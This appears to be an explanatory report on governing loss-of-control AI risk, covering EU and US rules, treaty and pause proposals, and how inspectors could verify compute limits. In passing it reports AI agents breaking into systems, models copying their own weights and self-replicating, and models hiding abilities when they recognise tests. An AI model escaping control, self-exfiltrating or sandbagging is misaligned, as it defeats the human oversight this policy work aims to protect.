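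A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 gives companies one way to meet these duties. It lists loss of control among four risks that they must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

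The code also sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Kind of incident | Deadline |
|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

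The code's deadlines are much shorter than the nearly four weeks OpenAI waited after finding the intrusion in the Australian Medicare portal case. But the report goes to the AI Office in Brussels, so a company could meet every deadline without telling Australia.

Another part of the Act covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in managing road traffic or critical digital networks. The people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. This is close to what an operator would need to stop an AI, at least one it has installed itself. However, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and this part will not apply until December 2027.

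The Act also has gaps where the danger may be greatest. It does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rules for general-purpose models mainly apply once a company puts a model on the European market, so they may not cover a model that the company uses only for its own research. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an unreleased model.

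### State laws in America

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading their control. They must also regularly send the state a summary of how they assess the risks of using models internally. This requirement addresses part of what the European rules may miss.

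A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Medicare intrusion hurt nobody, as far as anyone knows, so it would probably not have counted.

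From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours. Both laws should give officials earlier warning than they had in 2026, but neither creates a general power to order a shutdown. The fines are small for companies of this size. One with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Publicity and lawsuits probably worry such a company more than the fines do.

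### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened the first legally binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty requires countries to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI, consider whether some uses need a ban, and report to the other members on what they have done. These duties bind a country only after it ratifies the treaty, and the treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. The United States signed the treaty under Biden, but China did not sign it.

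The treaty does little to address the problem of a rogue AI, even in countries that ratify it. It does not cover national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. Governments can choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. Members review one another's reports but have no right to inspect.

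The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI, and the other is the Global Dialogue, where governments and others discuss how to govern it. Neither can make rules, and their mandate excludes military AI. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) recounts that in September the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack. The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway issued a declaration that people must keep control of AI. Aguirre welcomed the declaration, which adds to the political pressure on other governments, but he wants countries to license AI companies and enforce the rules themselves.

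### Which duties reach across borders

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells its model in Europe, including one based in California or Hangzhou. The European Commission's power to test a model is the closest thing to an international inspection that exists today. But a developer can avoid the Act by giving up the European market, which it might do if a model were valuable enough for its own research. And the Commission's strongest order only removes a model from sale in Europe. The same model can keep running in a data centre in Texas or Guizhou, where EU officials have no right of entry.

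American export controls also bind companies abroad. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, and that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened access to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These rules affect how much computing power a Chinese developer can use, but they don't require anyone to use it safely. They also don't limit American developers, who have the most powerful models.

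### Why governments have gone no further

Washington objects partly to international control itself. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". Trump is still open to some rules. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Shenzhen he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

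The other part is fear of losing the AI race to China. Bessent said in September that there is "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a much weaker one against both countries stopping together, provided each could check on the other. Bessent's other argument would apply even then. He thinks the best defence against attacks with Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead, and an agreement would not remove the models anyone can already download. But a limit on building more powerful models would leave the American lead roughly where it is, so his argument seems to be more a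 reason to negotiate carefully than a reason not to negotiate.

Beijing's public position sounds more favourable to international rules. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, and Xi has called for AI to be "always under human control". But China's statements on the two summits include no offer to slow development or accept outside checks. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. That is his account of Beijing's view, though it fits what China has agreed to so far.

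Some in China fear an American victory in the AI race as much as Bessent fears a Chinese one. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said China would never allow any country to dominate AI and was pressing ahead for that reason. He does not speak for the government, but if its leaders agree with him, each country's determination to stay in the race gives the other a reason not to slow down.

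## What rules have been proposed

Most of the rules now in force require AI companies to assess risks and report incidents, but leave them largely free to build what they like. Campaigners, researchers and the head of one leading AI company want stricter rules. Their proposals differ in what they forbid, what triggers them and which part of a loss of control they would prevent:

| Design | What it forbids or requires | What triggers it | What it would prevent |
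|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | No very large training runs and no research towards superintelligence | Computing used in training, number of chips | Anyone building an AI that people could not stop |
| Pacing | Slower improvement, with outside evaluators inside the companies | Abilities that tests reveal | Models improving faster than the means of controlling them |
| Red lines | No AI may do certain things, such as copy itself to other machines | The act, or the ability to do it | An escape, or an AI starting a war |
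| Safety case | The developer must show that a system is acceptably safe | A request to train or release a model | The use of a model whose risks nobody has examined |
| Limits on authority | No AI may command vital equipment | Connecting the AI to the equipment | Damage by an AI that an operator has let in |

Some plans combine several of these rules. *A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and others published in 2024, includes licences based on computing power, a ban on AI that improves itself, and a duty to justify each system's safety, according to the summary in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*.

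### A ban on superintelligence

Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 for an international ban on developing superintelligence. He says nobody knows how to keep control of an AI far more capable than people, and even if one scientist found a way, another company or country could build such an AI without using that method. Under his proposal, each member country would prevent the development of superintelligence at home, and the members would together deter everyone else. He thinks this is feasible for now because advanced AI takes scarce chips and enormous data centres, but he says better algorithms and hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

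Miotti had already helped draft a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A more recent draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

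One objection is that nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough to ban it. The MIRI draft defines it as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An inspector could hardly test for that, since the only conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. The draft gets around this by presuming that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limits count operations and chips, which inspectors can measure:

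| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| New training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| New training run below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Computing power of more than 16 H100 chips in one cluster | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

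The H100 is one of Nvidia's AI chips, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed. At half that speed, which is more realistic, they would need about four years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations. A small hidden cluster therefore could not break that limit in any useful time, although it could reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks.

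Scher and colleagues' main limit on training compute is low enough to rule out another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The European Union's special rules start at 10^25 FLOP and California's at 10^26, and those laws only impose duties. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that proposals for international agreements generally favour lower thresholds. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

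### Whether computing power measures danger

Counting training operations is a rough way to measure danger, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the number needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, training that now takes 10^24 operations would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and would no longer need approval.

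Governments could lower the limits every year to compensate, but they would eventually have to monitor household computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. They would instead ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and let monitored training runs use only approved methods. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but without the ban the treaty might gain only a few years. The ban also makes the treaty much harder to accept and to check, because research is harder to inspect than chips. They respond that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal a good deal.

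People also disagree about which operations to count. Scholefield and colleagues report that some would count only the first stage of training, while others would also count later training and use. The choice matters because some models give better answers when they calculate for longer during use, which a limit on training does not restrict. Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, which might help keep it up to date.

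A limit on training also comes too late for models that already exist. If somebody has trained an AI that could do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would also have to control its use, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive. No treaty can recall the open-weight models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiments, so a limit adopted now would mainly prevent the training of much more dangerous ones.

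### What a ban would cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) supports slower progress but not a ban, partly because he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure only a few years later.

If he is right, a long ban would lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, an invented and very generous figure, a ten-year delay would mean 300 million more deaths, and a 30-year delay 900 million. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies a halt. In a population of eight billion, a 10% chance means 800 million deaths on average, and a 1% chance means 80 million. So a ten-year ban that removed a 10% risk would save lives, but a 30-year ban would not, unless one also counts the future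 generations that extinction would prevent. Nobody knows the true figures, and people who disagree about them can reasonably disagree about the ban.

The MIRI draft would let people keep existing models and would exempt specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, to reduce the loss. That would preserve much of the benefit people get from AI today. It is much less clear whether specialised AI could cure diseases as fast as Amodei hopes.

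Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want a treaty that could last for decades. One possible shortcut, which Anthropic is working on, is to have AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would succeed, because an early system might not be able to solve the problem and a more capable one might not be trustworthy.

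A ban would also concentrate control. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and governments would track chips, training runs and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse these powers, and suggest defining them narrowly, making their use transparent and sharing control among countries. They add that the alternative could be worse, because the first company to build an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is 50 years away, people would live under the extra surveillance for decades and get little protection in return.

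### Slowing down instead

Amodei calls his own plan "pacing the frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out its steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess its models during training.
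2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Training would continue more slowly under this plan, so that testing and safeguards could catch up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

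Pacing needs an agreed sign that a company should slow down. The usual suggestion is a capability threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network. This measures danger more directly than a FLOP count does, but a developer may discover the ability only after training the model, and a model that recognises the test could hide it. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, says nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds of some kind. But each company chooses its own, and he says they move them for fear of falling behind.

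Evaluators inside OpenAI might have raised the alarm before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's responders saw some of the warning signs and let the test continue. An evaluator would have had to judge the danger better than they did, then persuade someone with the authority to stop the test. Amodei's plan would have evaluators check and report, but it doesn't give them the power to halt anything.

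Elon Musk, the head of xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but interpreted it more loosely. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not have prevented the July attack, which came from OpenAI's internal testing.

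Some critics think pacing asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, responds to Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The follow-up, published in November, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices developers and governments make, and proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence, and he objects that the company encourages others to race by racing itself. Much of the dispute between supporters of pacing and supporters of a ban is over whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe. An extra year or two might be enough if it can, but slower progress only postpones the disaster if nobody knows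 how to do it.

Others think pacing is too demanding. The Republican congressman Brett Guthrie told a conference in October that a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind, since "China's not going to stop", according to MeriTalk. At the same conference, Ted Lieu also ruled out a slowdown, and both men backed a mandatory kill switch. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, but they conclude that both countries have to stop.

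China has its own reasons for suspicion. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it cannot take the lead during a slowdown, which makes his third step much harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". According to Miailhe's article, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%, so an agreement that froze both countries at their current levels would suit the United States far better than China.

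### Red lines on what an AI may do

A red line applies to every model, however much computing power its training took. Common examples are bans on an AI copying itself to other machines or improving itself without human involvement. Such a rule could forbid either the ability to do these things or the act itself, and the choice makes a large difference.

Given Palisade's results, it is probably too late to ban AI systems that are able to replicate themselves, but a rule could still prohibit them from doing it. Such a rule would have to allow experiments like Palisade's, and that exemption, like the one for testing in the AI Kill Switch Act, could become a loophole.

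The law would bind developers and operators, because nobody can punish a rogue AI. It could prevent an escape if fear of penalties led companies to contain their agents better, but once an AI had copied itself, people would still need to find the copies. A red line on self-improvement is even harder to draw. Amodei says that developers increasingly use AI to help build its successors, so the leading companies would immediately be in violation of a strict rule. A looser rule would have to set how much of the work people must do themselves.

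Red lines have attracted more interest in diplomacy between the United States and China, where the main worry is war. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. They had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes what each of them wants:

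- Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and set up a military hotline for AI incidents.

"Nuclear-style" here refers to the arrangements that nuclear powers use to avoid accidental war, such as hotlines. These proposals would not limit how capable AI becomes, so they would do little to prevent a rogue AI from arising, but they might well stop one from starting a war. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to retaliate forcefully if China was behind the attack. If both governments had promised that only humans may order such attacks, each would have a reason, before retaliating, to ask whether a machine had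 malfunctioned, though it would still have to believe the other's answer.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the term for very different degrees of autonomy. The understanding Trump and Xi reached in November has this weakness.

Neither the US nor China has endorsed the proposals, and even red lines may be too ambitious for their official talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the talks as arms control. It says the analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion that the two governments define red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase.

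### Approval on the basis of a safety case

In a safety case, the operator of a system has to show that it is acceptably safe before using it. Under most laws, a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous before taking it off the market. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

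For AI, a developer might have to explain what a model could do if it turned against people, how staff would notice, and how they would stop it, and support each claim with test results. The regulator would not need to define superintelligence or choose the right threshold for the number of operations. It would need enough experts to judge the developer's argument, and many qualified people work for the AI companies. The evidence would also be weaker if the model could recognise tests.

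How much the rule can prevent depends on when it requires approval. If developers needed approval only before selling a model, they could still use it inside the company, as OpenAI did in July. Requiring approval before training would prevent that, but the developer would have to argue that a model is safe before it exists. A reasonable compromise might be to require a first safety case before training and a fuller one before the model gets tools or internet access.

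How strict a licensing system would be depends on what regulators believe. The MIRI draft would lift its ban only after something like a safety case for the whole field, including years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods work. A regulator who applied that standard would refuse every application to build superintelligence, so the licensing system would amount to a ban. Amodei would presumably expect a careful developer to qualify for a licence.

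### Limits on what an AI may control

Governments could also restrict what operators connect AI models to, rather than regulating the models themselves. A rule might bar any AI from sending commands to a power station or waterworks unless the staff can run the site without it and separate hardware blocks dangerous commands. The rule would apply regardless of how the developer had trained the model or whether anyone called it superintelligent.

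Such a rule would cover access that operators grant, but not access that an AI gains by breaking in. Its big advantage is that a country can adopt it alone and benefit even if China and everyone else ignore it. In return, utilities would give up some efficiency.

Regular shutdown drills could support the rule. An older proposal, ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and penalising companies that fail to comply. This would test whether the switches work, but not whether a hospital could manage without AI for a week. The Australian Signals Directorate's target of three months without outside connections is a better model for that.

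Some people would rather rely on resilience like this, as societies do with most dangerous technology, than restrict AI development at all. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks are much cheaper to carry out than to prevent, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders could eventually win, as in computer security, AI may become able to attack before their defences are ready. Britain's energy strategy runs to 2030, which suggests that this worry is realistic. The worry is a reason to restrict the most dangerous development while also building resilience, which needs no treaty.

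### What governments would need for a halt

Under any of the stricter designs, governments would need a practical way to stop AI activity. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, also of MIRI, distinguish three activities that governments might have to restrict: training new models, running existing ones, and training existing ones further. If nobody has built a dangerous model, restricting training may be enough. Once one exists, governments also have to restrict who runs it. They might have to restrict further training because it could give a harmless-looking model new abilities or remove its safeguards.

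They list 35 measures in six groups and rate how ready each one was in 2025:

| Group | Examples | What it mainly reaches | Ready | Needs much work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Locating chips | Shipment records, inspections of data centres | Training and running on known chips | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip factories | Controls on equipment, closing factories | Future training and running, by limiting new chips | 2 | 2 | 1 |
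| Monitoring computing | Limits on training, controls in data centres | All three activities, where monitoring works | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Other monitoring | Outside tests, whistleblowers, espionage | Projects and abilities that chip records do not reveal | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Limiting spread | Securing weights, restricting publication | Running and further training by outsiders | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Research | Banning some research, tracking researchers | New methods that would make other limits obsolete | 2 | 2 | 0 |

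Fifteen of the 35 needed no new technology, while eight, including chips that can prove their location, had no working prototype. "Ready" here describes the technology, not the economic consequences of using it. Governments could close a chip factory tomorrow, for example, but the economic damage would be severe.

Barnett and colleagues also compare plans for using these measures. The simplest is a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival countries could check it fairly easily because there are only dozens of highly advanced chip factories, and nobody would have to examine what each chip is doing. But the moratorium would have to start early because it leaves existing chips in use. In 2025 they cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

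Another plan, called "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that governments act only after AI has done substantial harm. Waiting that long makes a halt harder and more intrusive. Governments would first have to deal with the emergency, then limit training worldwide, and possibly control how people run existing models. If dangerous models had spread widely, the controls might have to extend to home computers.

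Agreements between countries usually grow in stages, and Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and measures that build trust. Miailhe takes the protection of the ozone layer as his model. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set common definitions and created a forum for comparing data, but it did not set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Seven weeks later, researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol.

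The ozone example is encouraging, but governments had time to negotiate after they saw evidence of the ozone hole. With AI, the evidence strong enough to convince every government might itself be a catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues therefore want countries to start tracking chips soon, before agreeing on any limits, because there are more chips to find each year.

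## Checking the computing that states declare

Neither the United States nor China is likely to limit its AI development unless it can find out whether the other is doing the same. Under most proposals, each government would declare its large data centres and what they do, and inspectors would check these declarations. Finding hidden data centres takes other methods.

### Why inspectors would count chips

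Inspectors could try to track anything that AI development needs, but data and algorithms fit on a pocket-sized disk, and skilled engineers can lie about their work. The large amount of electricity needed is hard to hide, though factories and towns use a lot of electricity too.

AI chips are relatively easy to track because they are expensive, have few other uses, and fill large buildings when there are enough of them to train a leading model. Only a few companies design them, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* quotes an older paper that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". "Excludable" means that a government can stop somebody from getting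 it.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres in the world, most of them without AI chips, and developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites.

Counting chips works much better for large numbers than for small ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. By its calculation, 100 high-end gaming cards match 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities equal about 48 gaming cards, a number that a large internet café might own.

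### Counting and watching the chips

Suppose a country declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Inspectors can count the chips and, because each has its own identifier, check a random sample against the country's register. If they visit during construction, they can also compare the building with its plans and look for hidden rooms.

The chips then have to stay where they are. Cameras can monitor them between inspections, seals can show whether anyone has opened a server, and guards from both sides can check what enters and leaves. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up most of this within a year or two. The main obstacle is persuading a country to let foreign inspectors in.

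Inspectors would have less to check if some of the chips could not take part in a large training run. A state could, for example, divide these chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow connection to everything else. They could still run a text service. But groups that train one model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights, and without compression each exchange is about as large as the model. For the 1,050-gigabyte model in the earlier example, one exchange at 10 megabits a second would take 9.7 days.

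Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need one soon, because it uses existing equipment and inspectors never see any code. But it could block services that produce video, and it may stop working if developers find ways to train with less communication.

It also works better for high limits than for low ones. At half speed, a group of 128 H100s would need about 50 years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, but would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 on its own in six months.

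### Re-running a sample of the work

For the other chips, the operator would keep a record of every job. The record of a training run would include the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the model's weights. To check part of the run, inspectors would start from one snapshot, repeat the calculation on a computer they trust, and see whether they get the next snapshot.

Suppose a year's work consists of 100,000 segments and 1% of them are false because the chips were doing something else. Inspectors choose 300 at random. Each has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment.

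The 300 segments are only 0.3% of the year's work, so about 30 similar chips could repeat them in a year, provided the job fits in their memory. The number of segments that inspectors need depends almost entirely on the share that is false:

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of finding one in 300 | Segments needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | About 60 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
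| 0.63% | 85% | About 470 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |

The third row gives the share that matters for the MIRI draft. At half speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations a year, and 0.63% of that is 10^24.

These figures hold only if the records are complete, because inspectors can't choose a job that nobody recorded. The choice must also be random, and the operator must hand over the records before learning which segments the inspectors have chosen. Otherwise it could make sure that those segments were genuine.

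The calculations must also be repeatable, but a chip can get different results from the same numbers if it adds them in a different order. For example, a chip that cannot store a number above 127 might replace anything larger with 127. If it adds 50 to 127 and then subtracts 50, it gets 77. If it first subtracts 50 from 50 and then adds the result to 127, it gets 127. Rounding causes similar differences, and many AI chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove these differences fairly easily when they run a finished model. Training is harder to repeat exactly, though in some experiments the natural variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

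Lastly, the check works only if repeating a false segment exposes it. If that happens only half the time, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. A dishonest operator could write "training" code that copies the expected weights from a file, so inspectors would get the same result whenever they ran it. An operator could also join genuine pieces of different training runs and present them as one run, in which only the joins would be false. If ten of the 100,000 segments contained joins, a sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including one.

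Inspectors can counter the second trick by running a quick test on every segment, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights. They can also require the operator to start from random weights and use the data in a random order, which makes it much harder to design a fake in advance. Baker and colleagues warn that these defences have had only limited testing and that someone may find a new way around them.

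### Whether the records are complete

Inspectors can look for unrecorded work by comparing the recorded jobs with what the chips could have done in the same time. The 10,000 chips can provide 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If the genuine records account for nearly all of those hours, too little time is left for a large secret project.

It is hard to work out how much chip time a job really needed. Depending on the job and the software, a chip may run at anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its top speed. Some training programs also repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that would otherwise take 10^25 operations may take 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could falsely claim such inefficiencies and secretly use the spare chip time for other work. Power meters help, but a chip's power use only roughly indicates how many operations it performed.

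If inspectors could account for 95% of the year's capacity, the remaining 5% would be nearly 8 × 10^24 operations. That is below the 10^25 at which the European Union's special rules begin, but almost eight times the MIRI draft's limit. A low limit is therefore harder to check as well as harder to negotiate, and checking it becomes harder still in larger data centres, where 5% is more operations. Baker and colleagues think such measurements are most useful when a small amount of undeclared work would not be a major concern.

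Inspectors could learn more from the power meters if they briefly saw the code. They would watch the operator run an approved job, record the pattern of power use, and later check only that the pattern had stayed the same. If it changed, they would ask to see the code again.

### Protecting the host's secrets

The records would contain nearly everything a rival company would want to steal. For a government that relied on AI for its defence, they might be as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons.

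Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the work on a computer that both sides control in different ways. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, so they know the results are genuine. The host controls the room around them, supervises the inspectors and limits what leaves. It might line the room with metal to block radio signals and search everyone for storage devices on the way out. The records go in, and only a yes or no comes out for each segment. Three hundred such answers contain less than 40 bytes, far too little to steal a 1,050-gigabyte model.

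Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". An alternative is Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that lets two parties run a program on encrypted data without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it in safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit. That is much easier than an inspection between rival governments, because a company that volunteers for a test has little reason to break the hardware's security.

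Governments could also do without most of this technology by letting inspectors see more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run could be extremely difficult to hide from inspectors who worked alongside the staff, questioned them and examined the hardware. That seems plausible for a data centre the inspectors know about. But a government that considers its models military secrets might refuse to give anyone that much access, and an agreement would then require the newer technology.

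### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle check a whole agreement, so if one failed, the others might still catch a violation. They distinguish methods that are available now from those that need more research. The times in the last column are Scher and Thiergart's estimates for the closest equivalent methods, counted from November 2024.

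| Layer | What it would catch | What stands in the way | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Security features inside the chips | Work that differs from the records; chips running without approval | Chips that a state could tamper with | 2 to 5 years |
| Taps on the links between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared job | The best versions need redesigned equipment | 2 to 5 years |
| Sensors, combined with re-running | False records; chip time missing from the records | Imprecise measurements and clever fakes | 1 to 5 years |
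| Whistleblowers | False records, secret projects, tampering with equipment | Loyal or frightened staff | No new technology |
| Interviews with staff | The same, through accounts that do not match | Staff who lie well | No new technology |
| National intelligence | The same, even if the host does not cooperate | Counterintelligence, and findings that other countries can't check | Already in use |

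In the third layer, methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. Re-running recorded work can show that it is genuine, but misses unrecorded work. Sensors can show that the chips did more work than was recorded, but not what the extra work was.

The layers of verification that rely on people also protect the technical ones. To fool the sensors, a government would need engineers to alter the meters and researchers to design a secret job with the right pattern of power use. Any of them might tell an inspector. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with its first Gemini models, so a project on that scale would be hard to keep secret. To protect informants, inspectors could meet all the relevant employees in private, for the same length of time, so that nobody stood out.

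A government could respond by using a small, loyal team and watching it closely. AI will probably make this easier, because it is taking over much of the work that those hundreds of people did. Whistleblowers may therefore become less useful just as the agreement becomes more important.

Adding layers also helps only if each can catch cheating that the others miss. A government that wants to cheat will look for the part of the agreement that is hardest to check. If all six layers are bad at detecting a project on a few hundred chips, for example, using six is little better than using one.

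### Checks built into the chips

Ideally, the chips themselves would provide the evidence, and inspectors would not have to visit so often. Engineers have proposed three main features.

The simplest check is of a chip's location. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 600 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

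The chip signs its reply with a secret key so the server can verify which chip replied. If someone extracts the key, a machine in Singapore can reply in the chip's place while the chip runs in Beijing.

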